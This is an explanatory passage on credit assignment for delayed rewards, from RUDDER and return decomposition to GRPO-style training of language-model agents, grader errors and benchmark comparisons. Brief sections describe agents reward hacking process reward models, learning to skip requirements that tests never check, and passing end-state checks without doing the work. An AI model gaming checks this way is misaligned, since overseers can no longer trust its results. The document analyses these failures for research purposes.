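RUDDER, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", learns those values from complete episodes. It trains a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. The network's task is to predict the episode's final return at every step. RUDDER then discards the original rewards and pays each step the change in the prediction:

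$$R_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}$$

The first payment is the first prediction, and a last payment covers the difference between the actual return and the final prediction. The payments therefore always add up to the actual return. With accurate predictions, the tutoring example works out as follows:

| Episode | Start | Help | Quiz | Exam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint, quiz pass, exam pass | 0.568 | +0.032 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 1 |
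| Hint, quiz pass, exam fail | 0.568 | +0.032 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Hint, quiz fail, exam pass | 0.568 | +0.032 | −0.2 | +0.6 | 1 |
| Solution, quiz pass, exam pass | 0.568 | −0.128 | +0.06 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Solution, quiz pass, exam fail | 0.568 | −0.128 | +0.06 | −0.5 | 0 |

The hint earns 0.032 whatever happens afterwards. The later payments can be larger, but they average zero. After a hint, half of the students gain 0.2 at the quiz and half lose 0.2. After a solution, 80% gain 0.06 and 20% lose 0.24. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the expected sum of all later payments is zero whenever each payment equals, on average, the change in $q$ from one step to the next. The program can then judge an action by its immediate payment alone.

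Apart from the opening 0.568, these rewards are the same as those a perfect potential would give. Arjona-Medina and colleagues stress that shaping adds to the original late reward, whereas RUDDER replaces it. The more important difference in practice is that RUDDER's forecasts come from a network trained on whole sequences, so nobody has to write down a potential.

A network trained on those sequences can easily learn to predict the reward without identifying the decisions that led to it. In a game where the player must pick up a key to open a door, the screen may show the key from then on. The network can then predict success perfectly from the last screen alone, without raising its forecast when the player picks up the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They reduce it by feeding the network the differences between successive steps. The key then shows up in the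 input only when the player takes it, so the network has to keep that event in memory to predict success. Training also penalises poor forecasts early in the episode, which teaches the network to raise its forecast as soon as it can.

Taking differences also improves accuracy. If the network's forecasts are all 0.1 too high, the error cancels in every reward except the first and last. Errors that change from step to step don't cancel, so some steps get reward they didn't earn.

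#### What an inaccurate predictor does

The last share of the reward keeps each episode's total unchanged even if the predictor is bad, so the best policy stays the same. But the shares may no longer be a fair guide to individual actions.

Suppose the network has learned to forecast the exam result using only the quiz result, not the kind of help. Its forecast starts at 0.568, then rises to 0.714 after a quiz pass or falls to 0.382 after a fail.

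| | Average pay up to the quiz | Average pay at the exam | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | −0.020 | +0.052 | +0.032 |
| Full solution | +0.080 | −0.208 | −0.128 |

The sums are correct, so a learner that adds up all rewards until March still prefers hints, although it again depends on a late reward. A learner that judges each choice only by that week's reward prefers full solutions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues offer both kinds of learner. Their simplest learner assumes an accurate predictor and uses only immediate rewards, while others also estimate future rewards. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove training reaches the best policy, because it can settle on a worse one.

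#### Results on small tasks and Atari games

The first tests of RUDDER used small problems designed to expose the weaknesses of competing methods. In one, the player makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two affect the score. Moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately but earns 150 at the end, for a total of 100. Any other opening earns 50 points immediately and nothing later. Over 100 trials at each delay, RUDDER reached 90% of the best possible return in far fewer episodes than temporal-difference learning or potential-based shaping, and its lead grew with the delay.

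The larger test covered 52 Atari games, with three training runs per game. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, and compared it with PPO alone. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and PPO alone in 23, which is close to an even split. The gains were much clearer in the four games that the team picked out for their late rewards:

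| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Q*bert | 28,763 | 16,631 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |

The last three rows show some of the worst losses. The team attributed most failures to the LSTM. It assigned reward to irrelevant events in Hero, overfitted to the first levels in Q\*bert, and suffered from explaining away in Double Dunk. These failures occurred even though the learner gave the redistributed rewards no weight when the network's final forecast missed by more than a fifth of the largest possible error. A network can pass this check by predicting the score well and still assign reward to the wrong steps.

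### Making the payments add up

RUDDER's network has to forecast the end of an episode from its first few steps, which is difficult when the episode is a thousand steps long. In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) avoid forecasting by looking for a reward $\hat R(s,a)$ for each state and action such that the rewards in an episode add up to its return.

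The obvious way to find it is to minimise the squared difference between each episode's return and the sum of its estimated rewards. But then the computer has to evaluate all thousand steps to get a single error. Ren and colleagues instead draw $K$ steps at random from the $T$ steps of the episode and scale up their sum:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R_{\text{ep}} - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in I}\hat R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

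Here $R_{\text{ep}}$ is the episode's return, $I$ is the random set of $K$ steps, and $\theta$ are the reward model's parameters. With 64 steps sampled out of 1,000, the method multiplies the sum over those steps by about 15.6 to estimate the sum over the whole episode.

The sampling has a useful side effect. A random sample gives a noisy estimate of the full sum, and the noise increases the squared error. On average, the loss equals the full version plus a penalty:

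$$\mathbb{E}\left[T^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(\hat R_\theta) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\right)\right]$$

The variance is taken over the steps of one episode, so the penalty favours rewards that vary little from step to step. Some preference of this kind is necessary because one total can't determine a thousand rewards. The penalty disappears when $K = T$. With $K = 1$, every step receives the average return of the episodes that contain it, divided by $T$.

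The two extremes give quite different answers in the tutoring example. We treat the help and the quiz result as separate steps, and assume that the model for the second step isn't given the type of help as an input. With $K = 2$, the best fit assigns rewards of 0.407 to a hint, 0.131 to a solution, 0.386 to a quiz pass and 0 to a quiz fail. Adding the reward for each kind of help to the expected reward for the quiz result gives 0.60 for a hint and 0.44 for a solution, which are the correct values. Adding 0.1 to the rewards for both kinds of help and subtracting it from those for both quiz results would fit equally well, so the individual rewards mean little.

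With $K = 1$, the credit is 0.30 for a hint, 0.22 for a solution, 0.357 for a quiz pass and 0.191 for a quiz fail. A hint is worth 0.574 in total and a solution 0.544. The hint still scores higher, but its lead has shrunk from 16 points to 3. Full solutions lead to more quiz passes, and the credit for a quiz pass is high partly because of students who passed after a hint.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running robots, with up to 1,000 steps per episode. Instead of giving a reward at every step, they gave the total at the end of the episode. Over 30 runs per task, their method generally learned faster and reached a higher final reward than RUDDER, uniform redistribution (the $K = 1$ idea) and two other methods. The version with the penalty did better than the version without it in most tasks. Sampling more than 64 steps helped noticeably only in the task with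 the longest episodes.

These tasks suit the method unusually well because the hidden rewards actually add up. An exam result is only roughly a sum. In the example, passing the quiz raises the chance of passing the exam by 40 percentage points after a hint but by 30 after a solution. Goals that require every step to succeed, such as an error-free proof, are much further from a sum.

### Rewards that cover an interval

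Many systems receive rewards only periodically, each for a series of decisions. A traffic controller may switch a light twenty times before it receives the drivers' journey times. Such a reward is *non-Markovian*, meaning it depends on more than the current state and action. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2022) shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning can fail with such rewards even when data is unlimited.

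The example has two steps. Half of the episodes start in state A, where the program can choose an action with a reward of 0.01, which leads to state C, or one with a reward of 1, which leads to state D. The other half start in state B, where the only action has a reward of −1 and also leads to D. Nothing more happens in either C or D, but the program receives the episode's total reward only when it leaves that state.

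Suppose the program already makes the right choice in A. Half of the episodes that pass through D then receive a reward of +1 and half receive −1, so the program estimates the value of D as 0. It estimates the value of C as 0.01, so it switches to the 0.01 action, which lowers its average return from 0 to −0.495 before discounting. Episodes reach D with different histories, and the program attributes losses that began in B to the action in A.

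*Off-policy* learning adds another bias because it reuses records from earlier versions of the policy, which may have differed in several choices at once. If one version played well throughout an interval and also tended to end it with a particular action, that action gets credit for the good play before it.

Han and colleagues fix both problems by having the program learn a value for the entire sequence of states and actions since the last reward, rather than for only the current state and action. In the example, the program then keeps "D after A" separate from "D after B" and finds the best policy.

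The policy's only inputs are still the current state and the number of steps since the last reward. This works if the reward is *past-invariant*, meaning that if one way of finishing an interval beats another after one beginning, it does so after every beginning. Sums of hidden rewards meet this condition. Rewards for teaching may not, since a worked example might help a student who has just struggled with a hint but bore one who has just read the solution. Han and colleagues also found that even when the reward is past-invariant, the best policy may still need to take the past into account, and they left those cases unsolved.

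Estimating a value for every sequence is hard for a network, so they split the estimate in two:

$$Q(\text{history}, s, a) = H(\text{history}) + C(s,a)$$

The history term $H$ accounts for the reward the program has already earned in the interval. Only $C$ depends on the current action, so the program uses only $C$ to improve its policy, which reduces the noise from events earlier in the interval.

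Han and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, scoring each method relative to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, trained with a reward at every step. With a reward every 20 steps, ordinary SAC scored 0.51 and the split versions scored 0.91 to 0.99. With a reward every 60 steps, ordinary SAC fell to 0.17, while the split versions tested stayed above 0.8. A network that estimated sequence values without the split scored 0.53 with a reward every 20 steps, so most of the gain came from the split. The method also beat ordinary SAC when the reward depended on the best single step in the interval instead of the sum.

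RUDDER did badly in both sets of robot experiments. Ren and colleagues and Han and colleagues both attribute this mainly to its need for fresh data from the current policy and its inability to reuse old records efficiently. Three researchers worked on both papers, and Han and colleagues had to adapt RUDDER's code for robots, so the two results are not fully independent evidence against it. In Han and colleagues' tests, uniform redistribution did well on a few of the easier tasks and poorly on others. Han and colleagues didn't compare their own method with randomized return decomposition.

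### Does the credit go to causes?

RUDDER and randomized return decomposition both learn from what tends to come before a high return, so they may give credit to something that did nothing to cause it. The same problem can arise when a language-model agent receives one score after hundreds of steps, or when overseers reward an action according to how useful they expect it to be.

Suppose that hints and solutions have no effect on the exam. Half of the students are strong and pass 80% of the time, and the other half are weak and pass 40% of the time. A teacher who knows the students gives hints to 90% of the strong ones and 10% of the weak ones, and solutions to the rest. The records don't mention ability. Among students who got a hint, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76% pass. Among those who got a solution, 44% pass. The overall rate is 60%, so RUDDER assigns a reward of +0.16 to a hint and −0.16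 to a solution. Both should be zero, because neither kind of help has any effect. RUDDER makes this error even though the network's forecasts are as accurate as the records allow and the redistributed rewards add up to the return.

The problem goes away if the program made the choices itself and the network sees everything the program saw. Two students who look identical to the program then get different help only by chance, so their results can be compared fairly. RUDDER comes close to this on Atari, because its network received the screen, the action and features from the policy's own network. Its failures there probably came more from poor learning than from hidden causes. Records of decisions by teachers or doctors are much riskier to use, since people act on things they don't write down.

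Passing the quiz after a hint earns 0.2, even though the quiz may only reveal what the student already knows. This does no harm if the forecast before the quiz was correct for the kind of help the student received, because the gains and losses at the quiz then cancel on average. If the network ignores the kind of help, they don't cancel, and its forecasts become inaccurate when the policy changes. Under the logging policy, 71.4% of students who pass the quiz go on to pass the exam, but under the new policy only 54.1% do. A network that takes the help into account would predict, under either policy, that a student who passes the quiz has an 80% chance of passing the exam after a hint and a 50% chance after a solution. Testing whether forecasts stay accurate when the policy changes is therefore useful, though a network could pass this test and still be wrong about hidden causes.

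Arjona-Medina and colleagues' main evidence on Atari is visual. In Bowling, their method assigned reward to the moves that steered the ball towards the pins, and in Venture it assigned more reward as the player approached the treasure. Those are plausible causes, but the team chose examples that a viewer can interpret, and nobody tested them by intervening. Although tiny, the grid task with two decisive moves is stronger evidence, because the designers knew which moves mattered and the program could succeed only by learning their value.

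A better test in a game would be to save the state, restart from it many times with different actions, and compare the average scores with the rewards RUDDER assigns to those actions. A school can't restart a student, but it could randomly give 300 students hints and another 300 full solutions. That would measure the 16-point gap with a standard error of about 4 points, though the school would have to wait until March for the results.

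## How do language-model agents learn from a score given only at the end?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, searching the web or clicking through an online shop. In each turn of an episode, the model writes text, usually reasoning followed by a command, and the software carries out the command and returns the result to the model. When the agent stops, a checker scores its work, for example by running tests on its code or comparing its answer with the correct one. Typically the agent gets 1 for success or 0 for failure, and no score before then.

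Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and puts the length of agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one setup for fixing software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Training has to use one final score to determine which of those token choices the model should repeat.

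### Comparing whole attempts

Many of the methods in the last section keep an estimate of each state's value. For a large language model, this usually means training a second network of similar size, which takes a lot of memory and can be unstable when rewards are late. *Group-relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no such network. The model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

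$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $A_i$ is the attempt's *advantage*. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides by $n-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5.)

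Training then raises the probability of every token in the successful attempt and lowers it for every token in the failed ones. To keep the model from changing too fast, training also caps how much any one token's probability can gain from an update and penalizes drifting from a reference model.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it helped or not. If the successful agent opened five wrong files before it found the bug, training makes all five mistakes more likely. Training also makes finding the bug less likely if another agent found it but then broke something else on its last turn. Over enough attempts these errors average out, because useful actions appear more often in successes. The averaging is slow, as it is when measuring the effect of one week's hint in the tutoring program.

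GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. If an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts and makes eight per task, all eight fail 85% of the time.

### Scoring each step

A *process reward model* is a separate model that scores every step, so the agent gets feedback long before the final score. It learns from labelled steps. People can mark each step as right or wrong, but Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that these labels are expensive, and that the resulting models are sensitive to noise and may not generalise to unfamiliar situations. Alternatively, a computer can restart the agent many times from just before and just after a step. If 20% of the attempts succeed from before the step and 50% from after it, the step was probably good. Basing the reward on the rise in the score, as RUDDER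 does, avoids rewarding the agent simply for taking more steps.

Restarting an agent partway through a task is harder than restarting a mathematical proof. The text so far is nearly the whole state of a proof, but an agent may also have edited files, logged in to a website or sent an email. Zhang distinguishes feeding the old text back into the model from restoring the environment to its earlier condition, and shows that comparing two actions from a fully restored state gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between them.

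Without restoration, the records may not even show which action was better. Suppose a web page loads in one of two versions, and the agent presses the left button on one and the right button on the other, always succeeding. If the log doesn't record the version, it would look the same whether the left button works on both versions and the right button on only one, or the other way round. Zhang therefore treats process reward models as proxies until someone has checked them against real restarts or continuations.

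An agent can also learn to write steps that score well but achieve nothing, a form of reward hacking. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, add that developers may not notice this if the step scores they use for evaluation share the assumptions of those used in training.

### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

Group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO), published in 2025, gets step-level information from the attempts that GRPO has already collected. It finds states that several attempts passed through and compares what happened afterwards.

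Suppose an agent has to clean a mug in a simulated house. Ten attempts reach the kitchen with the dirty mug. Four then go to the sink, and two of these eventually succeed. The other six go to the cupboard and fail. The average reward across the ten attempts is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so GiGPO gives the move out of the kitchen an advantage of +2 in the two successful attempts and −0.5 in the eight failed ones. The average advantage is +0.75 for going to the sink and −0.5 for going to the cupboard. GiGPO then adds each attempt's step-level advantage to its advantage from GRPO.

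If the group contains only these ten attempts, GRPO would give the move the same numbers. The comparison adds information when only some attempts reach a state. If an agent cleans the mug and then puts it in the wrong place, the training program compares that last move only with the moves of other agents holding a clean mug, so it can identify the last move as the mistake.

The method works only when different attempts reach matching states. This happens often in a simulated house with a fixed list of commands, but much less often on the open web.

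### Assigning credit in hindsight

*Hindsight credit assignment*, which dates from 2019, compares how common an action was among successes with how common it was overall. Both successful attempts in the example went to the sink, but only 40% of all attempts did, so the ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5. For the cupboard it is 0. In general, the ratio for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

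where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes the action. A ratio above 1 means that the action went with success.

A language model's actions are whole passages of text that seldom recur word for word, so counting them doesn't work as it does for two choices in a kitchen. Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, uses the language model itself to estimate the fraction's numerator. After a successful attempt, the program adds the outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. This is much faster than generating new text because the model only scores existing text. The program divides each score by the attempt's average, limits extreme values and multiplies the result by the discounted reward. It then standardises this signal across the group and adds it to the GRPO advantage, dropping any negative values in successful attempts.

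HCAPO divides by the average score in the attempt, which is a doubtful substitute for $\pi(a \mid s)$. If a routine action has probability 0.95 whether or not the model knows the outcome, its true ratio is 1, but with an average score of 0.8, HCAPO gives it 0.95/0.8 = 1.19. A decisive action whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when the model knows the outcome should get 2.5, but gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.63. The method can thus favour predictable actions over important ones. It also can't pick out the good steps in a failed attempt, because the reward is zero and multiplying it by any ratio still gives zero.

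Tan and colleagues report that "redundant" actions became rarer during training. But they define a redundant action as one to which the model assigns a low probability in hindsight, and the share of those would also fall if the model became more confident. Better evidence is that their agents finished a simulated shopping task in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for agents trained with GRPO.

#### A shortcut through Bayes' rule

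Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, show that in some tasks nobody needs to estimate the hindsight probability. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

Dividing both sides by $\pi(a \mid s)$ removes the policy:

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

If the action always leads to the same next state $s'$, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, then $P(\text{success} \mid s,a)$ equals $P(\text{success} \mid s')$. The ratio becomes

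$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s')}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

A step's credit is the probability of success after it divided by the probability before it. Going to the sink raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, so its credit is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, the same answer we got by counting.

Zhu and colleagues use the logarithm of this ratio as the credit, so the intermediate terms cancel when the credits are added up over an attempt, as they do in potential-based shaping. RUDDER instead uses the difference in the forecast. It would give twice as much credit for a rise from 0.4 to 1 as for a rise from 0.2 to 0.5, whereas the logarithm gives both the same credit because each multiplies the probability by 2.5.

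To estimate the probabilities, the program joins the attempts at a task into one graph and merges identical states. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The value of every other state is the average value of the states that followed it, multiplied by 0.95 so that longer routes are worth less. The program raises any value below 0.01 to 0.01 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. It then standardises the credits of the moves out of each state. Moves out of the same state share a starting probability, so the division by 0.2 cancels out, and the standardised credits depend only on how promising the next states are relative to one another.

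In the kitchen, every move to the sink gets +1.22 and every move to the cupboard gets −0.82. The two attempts that went to the sink but failed later still get +1.22 for that move. Adding GRPO's −0.5 leaves +0.72, so training makes the move more likely. GiGPO with equal weights gives the same move −1.0 in those two attempts.

GraphGPO, an earlier method, builds a similar graph but scores each state by its shortest observed route to success. A state from which one attempt in twenty succeeded therefore gets the same score as a state from which every attempt succeeded, if their shortest routes are the same length. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the average in their method with the best case, success on household tasks fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to GraphGPO's 91.0%.

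#### When the same action can lead to different states

The shortcut assumes deterministic transitions, which suits simulated houses and box-pushing puzzles but not students. Under the school's logging policy, a student passes the exam with probability 0.568, and a hint raises this to 0.6, so the ratio for a hint should be 0.6/0.568 = 1.06. If the next recorded state comes after the quiz, the tutor's credit for the hint also depends on the student's luck, and the ratio becomes 0.8/0.568 = 1.41 when she passes the quiz and 0.4/0.568 = 0.70 when she fails it.

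These two ratios average 1.06, but GraphHCA averages their logarithms, which gives slightly less than zero. Averaging logarithms can also reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose a safe action always leads to a state with a 50% chance of success, and a risky action leads equally often to a state with a 90% chance or one with a 20% chance. The risky action succeeds 55% of the time, but its average logarithm is −0.86, compared with −0.69 for the safe action, so the safe action gets more step-level credit.

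The other assumption, that only the current state matters, also fails when the number of steps is limited. A shopper who reaches the right product page at step 3 of 15 has a much better chance of succeeding than one who gets there at step 15, but GraphHCA treats both as the same state.

### Deciding where the credit should be finer

Step-level comparisons rest on the few attempts that happened to share a state, so they are noisier than a comparison of whole attempts. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, which mixes the two in different proportions at each step:

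$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A_t^{\text{episode}} + \lambda_t\,A_t^{\text{step}}$$

The episode-level advantage is essentially GRPO's, and the step-level advantage is GiGPO's. The weight $\lambda_t$ on the step-level advantage depends on how improbable the step's text was under the model that wrote it. The weight is $0.5 + 0.25\,c_t$, capped at 1, where $c_t$ is the step's average surprise per token divided by the average for the attempt. A step with average surprise ($c_t = 1$) gets 75% of its credit from the step-level advantage, and a step with twice the average gets all of it from there.

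The reasoning is that a model's uncertainty about its words is higher at real choices, where finer credit matters. However, uncertainty may also be high when the model is phrasing an unimportant remark. The main evidence that the weights fall on useful steps is that shuffling them among the steps of each attempt cut success from 96.9% to 88.5%.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) uses the model's own summaries to identify its important turns. A long search produces more text than a model can read at once, so the agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. Self-Credit requires each summary to cite, by number, the turns that supplied critical evidence. The training program then gives the cited turns in successful attempts a larger advantage.

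A model that earned extra credit for every citation could cite everything, so the program checks the citations against other attempts at the same question. It treats two searches as the same turn if they retrieved largely the same documents. A turn gets an even larger boost if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite it, no boost if both successful and failed attempts cite it, and a stronger penalty if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it. Turns that the model doesn't cite keep the ordinary GRPO advantage.

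Removing the penalty cut accuracy from 47.0% to 34.9% with the larger of two models and from 40.6% to 26.5% with the smaller. Without the penalty, the smaller model learned to keep searching without committing to an answer. Replacing the model's citations with random ones gave an accuracy of 38.6% with the larger model and 32.5% with the smaller.

### How large are the gains?

Most tests of the four methods have used small models and short simulated tasks. ALFWorld is a text-based house with chores such as heating an egg, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. In the table, "B" means billions of parameters.

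| | HCAPO | GraphHCA | GACA | Self-Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B, 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 7B; a 3B vision model | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 7B | Qwen3 8B, 32B; Gemma4-E4B |
| Tasks | ALFWorld, WebShop, search questions | ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban puzzles | ALFWorld, WebShop | Search and research questions |
| Main result, with GRPO in brackets | ALFWorld 91.4% (77.6%); WebShop 73.8% (66.1%) | ALFWorld 96.9% (73.4%); WebShop 82.4% (75.4%) | ALFWorld 98.2% (77.6%); WebShop 83.6% (66.1%) | BrowseComp-Plus 47.0% (33.3%) |
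| Lead over the strongest rival | 0.6 and 1.0 points | 2.8 and 0.4 points | 2.2 and 4.3 points | 5.6 points |
| Cost | 8.3% of training time | 0.06% of running time | 0.09 of about 372 seconds per update | No extra model pass, but about three times as many turns as GRPO |
| Who ran the baselines | Copied from earlier papers | At least partly copied | Copied from earlier papers | The same team |

The main results for HCAPO, GraphHCA and GACA are from the 7B models, and those for Self-Credit are from the 32B model. HCAPO's strongest competing method was GiGPO. GraphHCA's was GraphGPO, which tied with GiGPO on WebShop. GACA's was a version of GiGPO that also compares histories, and Self-Credit's was ECHO, which keeps selected turns instead of a summary.

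Zhu and colleagues say that all methods shared the same training settings, but their overall figures for HCAPO and three older methods match those in Tan and colleagues' paper to the decimal. Copied figures would be a problem because results depend heavily on the surrounding software. For GiGPO on ALFWorld with the 7B model, Tan and colleagues list 90.8%, Zhu and colleagues list 93.8%, and the GACA paper quotes 95.6% from a newer version of the software. The 4.8-point range is larger than any of the three ALFWorld leads in the table.

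GACA's tests show how much a copied baseline can exaggerate a new method's gain. Its 1.5B model scored 96.9% on ALFWorld, 24 points above the quoted GRPO figure. But when the same team trained a version using only episode-level credit, which is nearly the same thing as GRPO, it scored 85.9%, so the better estimate of the gain is 11 points. The 96.9% is probably also an overestimate, because the team trained one model, evaluated it 60 times during training and reported the best checkpoint. After 150 updates, the model scored 92.2%, below the 95.7% that GraphHCA reports for the same number of updates.

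Self-Credit has the fairest baselines, but its main test has only 83 questions, and with the larger model it beats ECHO by fewer than five questions. Part of its advantage over GRPO comes from the summaries, since a method that writes summaries but spreads credit equally scored 36.9%, compared with 33.3% for GRPO.

Yin and colleagues' results also suggest that step-level comparison doesn't transfer well between tasks. GiGPO, which gained 13 points in a simulated house, scored only 13.3% on GAIA, a set of open-ended research questions. GRPO scored 34.3% and the untrained model 23.4%, so training with GiGPO made the model worse at these web tasks, at least in this implementation.

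### Tasks that take hours

The tasks that papers on these methods call "long-horizon" are much shorter than those coding agents already attempt. WebShop stops after 15 steps and ALFWorld after 50, and Self-Credit's agents averaged about 39 turns. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the median attempt on one set of 113 coding tasks took 150 steps before training and 98 after.

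*QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's system for training agents on attempts that last hours and involve hundreds of interactions and nearly a million tokens. With this system, 48 training steps raised the company's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 model from 52.5% to 58.5% on a benchmark where agents build whole software repositories.

Wang and colleagues used GRPO's credit rule, so every piece of text that the program selected for training got the advantage of the whole attempt. Whole-attempt credit can therefore still produce gains at this length, although Chen and colleagues find that a single pass or fail gives a learner less information as tasks grow. Wang and colleagues compared their system with other ways of scheduling the hardware, so their results don't show whether step-level credit would have done better.

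GRPO can't compute any advantages until every attempt in a group has finished. If seven attempts take two hours and the eighth takes six, none of them can be used for training until the six hours are up, and expensive processors may sit idle in the meantime. QwenGyre moves processors between running attempts and training as the load changes, which made the whole process up to 1.85 times as fast as the standard arrangements. The model may also have changed by the time a slow attempt ends, so the training data comes from an older policy.

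A long attempt produces a tree of partly overlapping texts, because the agent summarises its history, hands jobs to sub-agents and retries failed calls. If the program treated each branch as a separate example, an attempt with ten branches would count ten times as much as an attempt with one. Wang and colleagues limit the number of branches per attempt, count shared text once and average within each attempt.

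They also give partial credit when time runs out. Suppose four attempts miss the deadline after passing 75%, 50%, 25% and none of the tests. Pass-or-fail scoring would give all four a zero, leaving no signal to learn from. Partial scores give advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

#### When nothing resets between tasks

All of this assumes that each attempt starts afresh, but a working assistant keeps its files, notes and mistakes from one job to the next. According to Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, Romain Froger and colleagues built sequences of tasks from two existing benchmarks and found that agents became less reliable as files and errors accumulated. Training on whole sequences improved reliability, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of task. Voss gives no figures for either effect, so it is hard to judge how large they are.

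Rewarding each task separately can encourage an agent to act in ways that hurt later tasks. Suppose a careless shortcut raises the chance of success on the current task from 60% to 70% but leaves a mess that lowers the chance on each of the next four tasks from 60% to 50%. Separate rewards encourage the shortcut, even though it reduces the expected number of successes over the five tasks by 0.3. Rewarding the whole sequence fixes the incentive, but it makes credit harder to assign because one score now covers the actions in all five tasks.

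Keeping state from earlier tasks can also help an agent. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared agents that kept their state across related research tasks with agents that started afresh on each one. Those that kept it generally found useful solutions earlier, although the benefit varied widely between models and kinds of task. The study tested existing agents without training them on the task sequences.

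Sometimes developers don't fully reset the environment between episodes because resetting is slow. A full reset of a phone takes several minutes, so the training system in *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) usually returns to the home screen instead. Files and clipboard contents can then carry over into the next episode. Without occasional full resets, some tasks would become trivial, presumably because an earlier attempt had already done the work. A check of the phone's final state would then pass even though the agent hadn't done the work in that episode.

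### When the verdict is wrong or missing

The final score can be wrong, although the discussion above assumes it is correct. Tests miss bugs and reject correct but unusual solutions, and language models that grade answers make mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that many reported successes on SWE-bench, a widely used set of software bugs, reflect weak tests or leaked training data.

Random errors are fairly harmless when successes are common. If an agent truly succeeds with probability $p$, and the checker passes a fraction $f$ of failures and fails a fraction $m$ of successes, the measured success rate is

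$$f + (1 - f - m)\,p$$

If a grader passes 10% of failed attempts and fails 10% of successful ones, the gap in average score between a better and a worse policy shrinks by a fifth, but the better policy still scores higher. Training is slower but still improves the policy.

On hard tasks, the same errors can produce more false passes than genuine ones. If an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts and the checker wrongly passes 5% of the failures, about 71% of all passes are false. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation. A lone pass among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size, even if it is false. GraphHCA would also spread the error, since a false pass raises the estimated value of every state on its route. One false pass among the six cupboard attempts would raise the cupboard's estimated value from the floor of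 0.01 to about 0.17 before discounting.

Systematic scoring errors are worse than random ones at any success rate. If the tests never check a requirement, an agent that skips it passes every time, and more training makes the agent skip it more reliably. A better rule for assigning credit to the agent's actions would only help it learn this faster.

A grader sometimes crashes without returning a verdict. Wang and colleagues insist that a missing verdict is different from a score of zero. Suppose two of four attempts succeeded, and the grader crashed on one of the successes. Both successes should get an advantage of +1. Storing the missing verdict as zero gives the ungraded success −0.58 instead, and training makes its actions less likely. QwenGyre therefore holds back a group of attempts until all its designated verdicts are valid. This avoids false zeros, but if graders crash more often on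 large, ambitious programs, the model will train mostly on small ones.

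## How can a policy be valued from records made by another policy?

The school in the tutoring example has a year of records in which the program gave hints 80% of the time. It wants to know how many students would have passed the exam if the program had given hints only 20% of the time. Each record shows the help one student got and her result, but nobody knows how she would have done with the other kind of help. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) identifies this as the main difficulty of off-policy evaluation. If the new policy would have chosen differently, the record has no reward for that choice.

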